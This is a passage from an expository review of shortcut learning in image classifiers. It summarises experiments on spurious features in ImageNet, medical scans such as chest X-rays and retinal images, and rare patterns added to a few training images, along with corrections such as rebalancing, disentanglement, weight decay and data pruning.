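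Subsampling to balance the backgrounds also removes most of the images in which the object does not match the label. About 800 of the 8,000 images would remain, and the number of these exceptions would fall from about 400 to 40, although the object would still match the label in 95 percent of the remaining images. Balancing both features would leave only about 80 images, which probably explains why accuracy on the training mix dropped to 71.1 percent in that case.

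Methods that find the exceptions from a first network's errors often had the same problem, because reliance on the two shortcuts peaks at different times. After one epoch, the standard network's predictions matched the background in 82.6 percent of validation images and the object in 60.6 percent. After two epochs, both figures were a little over 70 percent. The exceptions identified therefore depend on when the first network stops training.

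Developers can avoid the trade-off when they know about both shortcuts. Li and colleagues trained separate last layers on images with different features altered and combined the layers' outputs, which reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Alavi's method, Peel, uses a handwritten list of shortcuts and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0 to 94.1 percent.

The evidence for the same trade-off on ImageNet is weaker. Training the last layer on pictures with altered textures increased the effect of the watermark on cartons from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three pictures out of 50. The background gap grew by less than half a point.

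### Large pretrained models

Newer and larger models tend to rely more on shape. In the suppression test, CLIP's results were close to those of people in every column. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in every version they tested of DINOv2 and of OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, on small pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape.

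A model that prefers shape can still rely on other shortcuts. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points in three versions of CLIP that were not further trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of web images used to train two of these versions, so the association exists outside ImageNet too. However, the effect was much narrower than in the ResNet-50. Across all classes, the watermark raised the average probability of "carton" by at most 0.03 points, so it seems to help CLIP recognize a carton when the picture already looks like one, without making it mislabel other objects as cartons.

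The final stage of training can matter as much as the size of the pretraining data. SWAG is a set of models pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. When Li and colleagues trained only a new last layer for one of them, its background gap was 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone. A version with all its layers fine-tuned on ImageNet had a gap of 4.4 points.

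Neuhaus and colleagues tested large models on Spurious ImageNet, a set of 7,500 pictures, each showing one of 100 harmful spurious features without the object itself. The score is the probability that a model rates the class as more likely for a real example than for a picture with only the spurious feature, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A picture entered the set only if at least two of four chosen networks misclassified it. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often such errors occur in practice.

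| Model | Pretraining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | None beyond ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | None beyond ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes | 0.917 |
| CLIP ViT-L, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 2 billion web images with captions | 0.912 |

The larger ImageNet has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders. A feeder then no longer always comes with the label "hummingbird", so training directly penalises confusing the two. CLIP, trained on 2 billion web images, did no better than networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet, a much smaller labelled collection. Even those networks still often classified flags as flagpoles and shopfronts as bookshops.

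## Medical scans with a confounder of adjustable strength

Nobody set the agreement rates in ImageNet, but researchers can set them in medical image collections that record details about each patient, by choosing which patients to include. Medical researchers usually call a spurious feature a confounder. Müller and Berens trained networks on the handwritten digits described earlier and on two sets of medical images, each with a different confounder:

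| Dataset | Core task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Low digits (0–4) or high digits (5–9) | Thin or thick strokes |
| Chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or none | Patient's sex |
| Retinal scans | Drusen (deposits under the retina) or none | An artificial filter that removes one narrow band of fine detail |

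In each training set, the spurious feature matched the core feature in 95 percent of the images, and both labels were balanced. The networks for X-rays and retinal scans were ResNet-18s without pretraining.

The results are AUROC scores (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), as they were for the digits. AUROC is the probability that a network scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. A classifier that used only the spurious feature would score 50 percent on a balanced test set and 5 percent on the inverted sets used here.

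| AUROC after standard training at p = 95% | Original test set | Balanced test set | Inverted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| X-rays | 79% | 79% | 46% |
| Retinal scans | 99% | 92% | 74% |

The retinal result on the inverted set is the least certain, with a standard deviation of 15 points across five training runs.

An AUROC of 46 percent does not mean that the network had learned nothing about effusion. In some pairs of patients, both have the same sex, so only the lungs can separate them. In others, the sexes differ and point the wrong way. The balanced and inverted sets contain these pairs in different proportions, so the two scores give a rough estimate for each kind of pair, assuming that the network is always right when sex points the right way:

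| Estimated share of pairs ranked correctly | Same spurious feature | Misleading spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96% | 87% |
| X-rays | 87% | 42% |
| Retinal scans | 98% | 71% |

The X-ray network could therefore detect effusion fairly well when comparing two men or two women. When the patients' sexes suggested the wrong answer, sex outweighed the signs of effusion in somewhat more than half of the pairs.

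The original X-ray test set did not reveal the problem because effusion is about equally common in men and women. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) measured a correlation of only 0.01 between effusion and sex in CheXpert, so the test set was probably already close to balanced. Testing on new images with the same correlation as the training set would have been even more misleading. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier version of the X-ray experiment, in which the AUROC was 98.5 percent on such images, 80.5 percent on a balanced set and 45.8 percent on one with the correlation reversed.

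Both studies also trained their baseline networks to predict the spurious feature as a second task. This directly rewarded the X-ray networks for extracting the patient's sex, which may have made them rely on it more than an ordinary effusion classifier would.

### Rebalancing and disentanglement

Müller and Berens compared standard training with several corrections. The simplest, rebalancing, samples all four groups equally often, as Kumar did on Waterbirds. In the earlier X-ray study, each majority group had 10,400 images and each minority group had 546, so rebalancing would repeat each minority image about 19 times.

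Disentanglement changes the network instead. The network summarises each image as four numbers, and uses two of them to predict the disease and the other two to predict the spurious feature. Training adds a penalty when the two pairs of numbers carry overlapping information. One way to measure the overlap is distance correlation, which works on a batch of images in three steps:

1. Calculate how far apart every two images are according to the disease numbers.
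2. Do the same with the numbers for the spurious feature.
3. Check whether images that are far apart on one measure also tend to be far apart on the other.

In theory, the distance correlation is zero only if the two pairs of numbers are statistically independent.

| AUROC on the inverted test set, p = 95% | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88% | 46% | 74% |
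| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Both | 98% | 85% | 98% |

The distance correlation penalty alone barely helped on the X-rays. One likely reason is that the labels are strongly correlated at p = 95 percent. Numbers that predicted both labels perfectly would also be correlated, so without rebalancing, the penalty works against accurate prediction.

Rebalancing alone raised the X-ray score almost as much as both corrections together, but it left more information about sex in the disease numbers. A simple classifier predicted the patient's sex from those numbers with 85 percent accuracy after standard training, 67 percent after rebalancing alone and 54 percent after both corrections, where chance is 50 percent.

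### Varying the agreement rate up to 98 percent

Müller and Berens then varied the agreement rate in training but kept the same inverted test set. For each rate, they reported how many points of AUROC each correction gained over standard training.

| Dataset | Agreement rate at which clear gains appear | Largest gain at p = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Above 85% | 10 points |
| X-rays | Already at 70–85% | 39 points |
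| Retinal scans | About 90–93% | 24 points |

At 98 percent, the best corrections gained 25 to 30 points on the digits and 40 to 50 on the retinal scans.

Müller and Berens conclude that reliance on shortcuts grows with the strength of the correlation. The sweep supports this only indirectly, because it measures how much correction helps. A small gain can mean that the network hardly relied on the spurious feature, or that the correction did not work. At p = 95 percent on the X-rays, distance correlation gained 3 points over the baseline and rebalancing gained 38, so the 3-point gain is a poor measure of how much the baseline relied on sex. No method produced gains on the digits at rates up to 85 percent, which is better evidence of low reliance because several of the same methods worked well at higher rates.

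Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, measured performance on reversed test sets directly. In one experiment, they added a small text tag to between 0 and 100 percent of the training CT slices that showed a lung lesion, and to none of the others. In the test set, only the slices without a lesion had the tag. With balanced classes, tagging 10 percent of the lesion slices in training gives an agreement rate of 55 percent, tagging half gives 75 percent, and tagging 80 percent gives 90 percent.

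AUROC on the reversed test set fell as the tag became more common in training. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, it fell from 84 to 2 percent, so they followed the tag almost completely when it was at full strength. For networks pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans, it fell to 22 percent. When the spurious feature was a noise-reducing filter too subtle to see, the ImageNet networks fell from 70 to 1 percent and the RadImageNet networks from 83 to 60 percent. The datasets were small, with 500 CT slices for training and validation, which may have made the lesions harder to learn.

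### Why the X-rays are affected earliest

Sex was the hardest of the three spurious features for Müller and Berens' networks to read, but effusion was even harder. The relative ease of the two features therefore matters more than the ease of the spurious one alone. The researchers used balanced images to test how well a simple classifier could recover each feature from the relevant pair of numbers. The table gives the results for MINE, a disentanglement method that was among the best at separating the features.

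| | Core feature recovered | Spurious feature recovered | Switch point in Li's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| X-rays | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| Retinal scans | 91% | 95% | 96% |

The last column applies Li's two-feature model. In that model, if the shortcut predicts the training label better than the core feature does, the network follows the shortcut when the two conflict. If a network misreads sex in 10 percent of X-rays, and sex matches the label at rate p, then the network's reading of sex matches the label at rate 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). That rate equals the 80 percent accuracy for effusion when p is 87.5 percent.

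The order matches the sweep, but the values for the X-rays and digits are only two points apart, and corrections helped on the X-rays well below 88 percent. Using the accuracies from standard training instead gives 73 percent for the X-rays, 87 for the digits and 88 for the retinal scans. These values are closer to the sweep, but the calculation is partly circular because the shortcut had made the core features harder to recover from those networks. The model also assumes that the network's errors on the two features are independent. A spurious feature can also lower AUROC before it determines most predictions in cases where the two features conflict, so gains from correction may start below the switch point.

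### Perfect correlations that do little harm

Jabbour and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which a patient's characteristics correlated one-to-one with the diagnosis. They trained one network on data with this correlation and another on a similar number of patients without it, then tested both networks on patients whose characteristics and diagnosis were unrelated.

| X-ray collection | Diagnosis | AUROC without the correlation | AUROC with sex matching the diagnosis in every training case |
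|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital | Heart failure | 81% | 66% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 78% | 53% |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 82% | 63% |

A classifier that used only sex would score 50 percent on these test sets. Networks trained to predict sex from the X-ray had an AUROC of 96 percent in the first collection and almost 100 percent in the other two. Maps of the influential image regions highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades. The heart failure result is the least precise because its test set had only 111 patients.

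Choosing patients by sex also changes the training set in other ways. To avoid this, Jabbour and colleagues kept the same patients and blurred each X-ray at one of two strengths, depending on the diagnosis. They chose three pairs of strengths, which varied in how easily a network could tell the two strengths apart. The networks had to diagnose heart failure, and blur strength again correlated perfectly with the diagnosis in training. A network trained without the correlation had an AUROC of 82 percent.

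| How well a network can identify the blur (AUROC) | Pretrained on ImageNet, all layers trained | Pretrained on X-rays, all layers trained | Pretrained on X-rays and pneumonia, last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 53% | 59% | 69% |
| 85% | 51% | 64% | 74% |
| 73% | 62% | 83% | 82% |

Networks pretrained on X-rays lost no AUROC when the blur was hard to identify, even though the blur matched the diagnosis in every training image. Perfect agreement with the label is therefore not enough to make every network rely on a spurious feature. But networks pretrained on ImageNet lost 20 points of AUROC even with the blur that was hardest to identify.

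The last column shows results for a correction that, unlike rebalancing, works without any minority images. The researchers first trained the network to detect pneumonia in patients for whom the blur was uninformative, then froze all but the last layer and trained that layer on the correlated heart failure data. Because the blur did not help detect pneumonia, the first stage did little to make the frozen layers encode it. The same method raised AUROC from 59 to 73 percent when sex was the spurious feature, and from 66 to 84 percent when it was age.

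In *SpurBreast* (2025), a study of breast MRI scans, the effect also depended on the kind of spurious feature. Test accuracy fell to about 50 percent when the scanner's magnetic field strength or the vertical orientation of the image matched the tumour label in training. Accuracy stayed above 70 percent for the weaker features.

### How strong the correlations are in practice

The correlation between sex and effusion in these experiments is artificial. Jabbour and colleagues found that effusion's natural correlation with age was stronger, at 0.18 in CheXpert and 0.24 in MIMIC-CXR. With two balanced classes, those values would mean agreement in only 59 and 62 percent of cases.

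Much stronger correlations arise when researchers combine images from different sources. Müller and Berens justify their 95 percent setting with the example of COVID-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that many published detectors had been trained on datasets in which all positive X-rays came from one source and all negative ones from another. The source therefore matched the label in 100 percent of images, although any one visible sign of the source may have matched it less often.

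They recreated such a dataset from 408 positive images, collected from publications and websites, and more than 112,000 negative ones from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Networks trained on it lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. To find out what the networks relied on, they swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body between a positive and a negative X-ray. Putting the positive image's marker on the negative image raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

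Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the other dataset, even though both classes came from one region. The positive and negative images still came from separate collections. But not every COVID-19 dataset has the same shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether image sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative X-rays. They could in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

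Hospitals can also differ in how common a disease is. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 percent showed pneumonia, with NIH X-rays, where 1.2 percent did. The correlation between hospital and pneumonia works out to 0.49. Predicting pneumonia for every Mount Sinai image and no NIH image would be right for 81 percent of all images, compared with 90 percent for never predicting pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone still gave an AUROC of 86.1 percent.

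A network trained on both hospitals scored 93.1 percent on the combined test set, but only 80.5 percent on images from Mount Sinai and 73.3 percent on images from the NIH. Networks trained on one hospital scored about the same on that hospital's images, so the high combined score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. A separate network identified the hospital correctly in more than 99.9 percent of images from these two sources.

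Zech and colleagues then varied how much the pneumonia rate differed between the two hospitals. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5 percent of the patients overall had pneumonia. The researchers tested the networks on new patients from the same hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Correlation between hospital and pneumonia | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
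|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.22 | 84.9% | 68.3% |
| 1% / 9% | 0.18 | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 5% / 5% | 0.00 | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 9% / 1% | 0.18 | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.22 | 89.9% | 64.1% |

Even a correlation of 0.18 raised the score at the familiar hospitals by 7 to 12 points but did not raise it in Indiana. The overall agreement rate in these sets is only 54 percent, because most patients at both hospitals are healthy. But at a ratio of 9 to 1, 90 percent of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital, so the hospital is useful for ranking patients. The apparent decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of its 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia.

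A confounder can also come from treatment. Doctors often treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that detects the drain will find patients who are already being treated and may miss those who still need a diagnosis. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks on up to 24,000 CheXpert images and tested them separately on pneumothorax patients with and without drains. They compared their results with those from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), which had found the same problem in NIH images.

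| Training and test data | AUROC with drains | AUROC without drains |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, tested on CheXpert | 85% | 77% |
| CheXpert, tested on NIH images | 81% | 66% |
| Earlier study, NIH images | 94% | 77% |

These scores show the effect of drains but not how strongly drains and pneumothorax were correlated in training. Patients with drains may also differ in how visible the collapsed lung is, which could account for part of the gap. But the gap is not inevitable. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues found that a network with an AUROC of 98.1 percent for simple pneumothorax did about as well in every patient subgroup they examined as in the whole test set.

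## Patterns that occur in only a few training images

In most of the experiments so far, every image has some form of the spurious feature, such as a digit's colour or a bird's background. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) found in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* that a network can link a pattern to a class even when only one to three of 50,000 or more training images contain it. This seems to rule out a minimum strength that a correlation must have before a network learns it.

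They were partly motivated by privacy. Leino and Fredrikson had described a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. It gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any image with a pink background, so an outsider could infer that such a picture was in the training set.

### Adding a pattern to a handful of images

Yang and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The experiment had three steps:

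1. They chose a target class, such as the zeros, and a fixed pattern.
2. They added the pattern to between 1 and 5,000 random training images of that class, or up to 1,000 in CIFAR-10, and left all the other images unchanged.
3. They trained five networks with different random seeds and compared their predictions for test images with and without the pattern.

Their measure, the spurious score, is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the target class by more than 1/C, where C is the number of classes. All three datasets have ten classes, so the probability must rise by more than 10 percentage points. For example, if the target class is zero and adding the pattern to a picture of a seven raises the predicted probability of zero from 2 to 13 percent, the picture counts towards the score even if the network still classifies it as a seven.

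The most visible pattern was random noise across the whole image. Its spurious score was significantly higher with three patterned training images than with none, in all three datasets and for both target classes tested. On CIFAR-10 this happened even though training randomly shifted and mirrored the images, so the pattern did not stay in one place.

Patterns spread over the whole image generally had higher scores than small ones, such as a square in a corner, and they also changed the image more. The table gives the average distance between a CIFAR-10 image with the pattern and the same image without it, calculated as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values.

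| Pattern | Average change to a CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|
| Small, weakest | 0.84 |
| Small, medium | 2.57 |
| Small, strongest | 4.34 |
| Noise, up to 25% of full brightness | 7.72 |
| Noise, up to 50% | 14.54 |
| Noise, up to 100% | 23.20 |

Across all the patterns, this distance correlated with the average spurious score at 0.98 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on MNIST and 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST. Spreading a pattern out or increasing the total change to the image would make the pattern more available, but the experiment does not show whether spreading matters apart from the total change, because even the weakest noise changed a CIFAR-10 image more than the strongest small pattern did.

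Susceptibility also depended on the type of network. Only fully connected networks learned the strongest small pattern from fewer than 100 patterned images. A small convolutional network needed slightly more, and the larger convolutional networks used on CIFAR-10 did not learn it. Networks with more parameters were not consistently more susceptible.

### Higher probabilities and wrong answers

Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. Across all the networks, it stayed between 97.6 and 98.3 percent on MNIST, between 85.9 and 90.3 percent on Fashion-MNIST, and between 87.6 and 89.3 percent on CIFAR-10. A developer who looked only at these figures would not notice the pattern.

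Yang and colleagues also added the pattern to every test image outside the target class. This lowered accuracy even for networks trained without any patterned images, especially with the strongest noise, presumably because the noise obscures the object. Accuracy began to fall further when the training set contained around 10 to 100 patterned images, or roughly 0.02 to 0.2 percent of the data. One to three images can therefore be enough to shift a network's probabilities, but more were usually needed to change its answers.

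Yang and colleagues tested natural contexts using NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different settings. They linked a context, such as grass or dim light, to one class through a few training images, then counted how many test images from other classes the networks assigned to that class. Ten training images, less than 0.02 percent of the total, significantly increased the count in five of nine trials. At the usual 5 percent level, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. With grass and dim light, 100 images significantly increased the count in every trial.

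Removing the patterned images after training did not undo the effect. Yang and colleagues trained networks for another 70 epochs without those images, and also tried a method that estimates how the networks would have turned out without them. Spurious scores stayed about the same in both cases. One likely reason is that no remaining image contains the pattern, so nothing in the data penalises the network for responding to it.

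### How often a pattern occurs and how reliable it is

These results conflict less with the earlier experiments than they seem to, because the two sets of experiments varied different properties of the association. In the experiments with coloured digits, every image had a colour, and the researchers varied its reliability, meaning the share of images with that colour that belonged to the associated class. Yang and colleagues varied the pattern's frequency, meaning the share of training images that contained it, and kept its reliability at 100 percent.

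| Feature and class | Training images with the feature | Frequency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added pattern, zeros in MNIST | 3 | 0.005% | 100% |
| Fully visible feeder, hummingbirds in ImageNet | About 200 | 0.015% | 100% |
| Land background, landbirds in Waterbirds | 3,554 | 74% | 98% |
| Water background, waterbirds in Waterbirds | 1,241 | 26% | 85% |

The usual measures of correlation combine how often a pattern occurs with how reliably it predicts the class, so they make a rare pattern look negligible. Suppose that 6,000 of 60,000 digits are zeros, and that three of those zeros and no other images contain the pattern. A rule that predicts "zero" when the pattern is present and "not zero" otherwise is right for 54,003 images, only three more than always predicting "not zero". The correlation coefficient between the pattern and the class is 0.02, the same as when a balanced binary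 feature matches the label in 51 percent of images from two balanced classes. Yet every training image with the pattern is a zero, so training does not penalize the network for treating the pattern as certain evidence.

### Why a rare pattern can have a large effect

Yang and colleagues also analysed a linear model trained with squared error, in which the two classes have labels of +1 and −1. The core feature has a squared size of I and noise with a variance of V. The pattern has a squared size of S and noise with a variance of v, and occurs in a share q of the training images, all in the +1 class. When q is small, solving their equations shows that adding the pattern to an image raises the model's output by about

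V/(V + I) · q/(q + v/S).

The first factor limits how much the pattern can add. It is zero when the core feature has no noise and grows as the core feature becomes less reliable. The second factor depends on frequency and reaches one half when q equals v/S. If the pattern is large and nearly free of noise, v/S is tiny and very few images are needed. With V = 0.5, I = 1 and S = 5, the formula gives:

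| Share of training images with the pattern | Rise in output, noisy pattern (v = 0.1) | Rise in output, clean pattern (v = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The clean pattern has most of its possible effect once it occurs in one image in 1,000. Yang and colleagues describe this as a phase transition at a frequency of zero. This transition may also explain why fully connected networks learned small corner patterns in MNIST, where the corners are otherwise almost always black.

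The formula suggests two corrections, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random input noise. A penalty of strength λ or noise with a variance of λ adds λ to both V and v. For the clean pattern in 0.1 percent of images, setting λ to 0.1 reduces the rise in output from 0.28 to 0.02. Yang and colleagues do not claim that the linear analysis carries over to neural networks, but both corrections lowered spurious scores in their networks and improved accuracy on patterned images. Limiting the size of each gradient did not produce these improvements.

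Weight decay had the opposite effect on Waterbirds, where a strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy. The penalty discourages a network from using evidence that occurs in only a few images. This helps when the evidence is a spurious pattern, but hurts when it comes from the few birds pictured against an unusual background, because the network needs those images to learn not to rely on the background.

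### Which images contain the pattern

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that adding a pattern to the same number of training images can have almost no effect or a nearly total one. They first trained a network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs and ranked the images by how far its predicted probabilities were from the correct answer. They then drew a vertical line through the centre of 100 images from one class, which is 2 percent of the class and 0.2 percent of the training set. To measure how much the network relied on the line, they drew it on test images from another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

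The network misclassified almost none of the test images when the line was on the 100 easiest training images, but nearly all of them when it was on the 100 hardest, even though the line was equally frequent and reliable in both cases. In runs with images of intermediate difficulty, reliance on the line rose faster and faster as the images became harder.

This agrees with the first factor in the linear formula. If the network can already recognise the object, the loss on that image is small and the line can hardly reduce it further. On a hard image, which the network might otherwise have to memorise, the line is an easy way to reduce the loss. The hardest images may also look like other classes, so training on them would teach the network to follow the line even when the object suggests a different class.

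When the line was on easy images, the network relied on it during the first half of training and then stopped, but when the line was on hard images, reliance stayed the same or increased in the second half.

The same experiment on text gave a similar result. The task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Mulchandani and Kim added the word "never" to 100 of 57,498 contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4 percent without the added word, 55.2 percent when they added it to the easiest examples, and 1.0 percent when they added it to the hardest.

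They also tested a natural feature by training networks to tell men from women in CelebA portraits. In the training set, some of the men wore glasses but none of the women did, and the networks misclassified many women with glasses. Removing the hardest 10 percent of the men with glasses significantly raised accuracy on these women. Removing the easiest 97 percent did not help, so the few hard portraits that remained were enough to keep the shortcut.

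Removing the hardest images in each class also reduced the problem, and a developer can do this without knowing which portraits include glasses. This method does not suit Waterbirds, because the background makes most majority-group images easy and the hardest images are mainly the exceptions. For that dataset, Mulchandani and Kim used group labels to remove the hardest images from the majority groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8 to 90.9 percent, while average accuracy, weighted by the training mix, fell from 98.1 to 92.5 percent. They also made the two classes equal in size, which may account for part of the gain. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) also addresses how to choose better training subsets when group labels are unknown.

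### Many backgrounds for each class

A spurious feature can also have little influence even when it is present in every image and perfectly reliable. In the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed black silhouettes of MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit had its own set of 1 to 64 photographs, so the background identified the digit in every training image. In the main test, the same photographs appeared behind the wrong digits.

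There were about 5,400 training images of each digit, so adding photographs meant that each one appeared less often. These are the results for a small convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters:

| Photographs per digit | Training images per photograph | Accuracy with swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 1,360 | 37.5% |
| 8 | About 680 | 71.3% |
| 32 | About 170 | Over 91% |
| 64 | About 85 | Over 91% |

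With one or two photographs per digit, the network almost always gave the digit paired with the background. With eight, it did so for 26.9 percent of the test images, which accounts for nearly all of its errors. In the coloured-border experiment, however, each class had a single colour, and a network trained at the same agreement rate scored at chance without the borders. With 32 photographs per digit, a network that uses the backgrounds in Hidayat's data has to learn which digit goes with each of 320 photographs, and learning the shapes of ten digits may be easier.

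This also helps explain why a network can respond to noise in three images but mostly ignore a photograph that appears in 170. The noise is a single conspicuous pattern that sets those three images apart from the others, while each photograph is one of hundreds. The measures also differ, because Hidayat counted final answers and the spurious score reflects smaller changes in probability.

The number of photographs needed to weaken the shortcut depends on the network and how it is trained. With eight photographs per digit, two larger networks reached only 13.0 and 26.6 percent accuracy, possibly because they could learn more backgrounds. Hidayat trained all these networks with squared error. Switching the small network to cross-entropy, the logistic loss for several classes, lowered its accuracy at eight photographs per digit by 33 percentage points.
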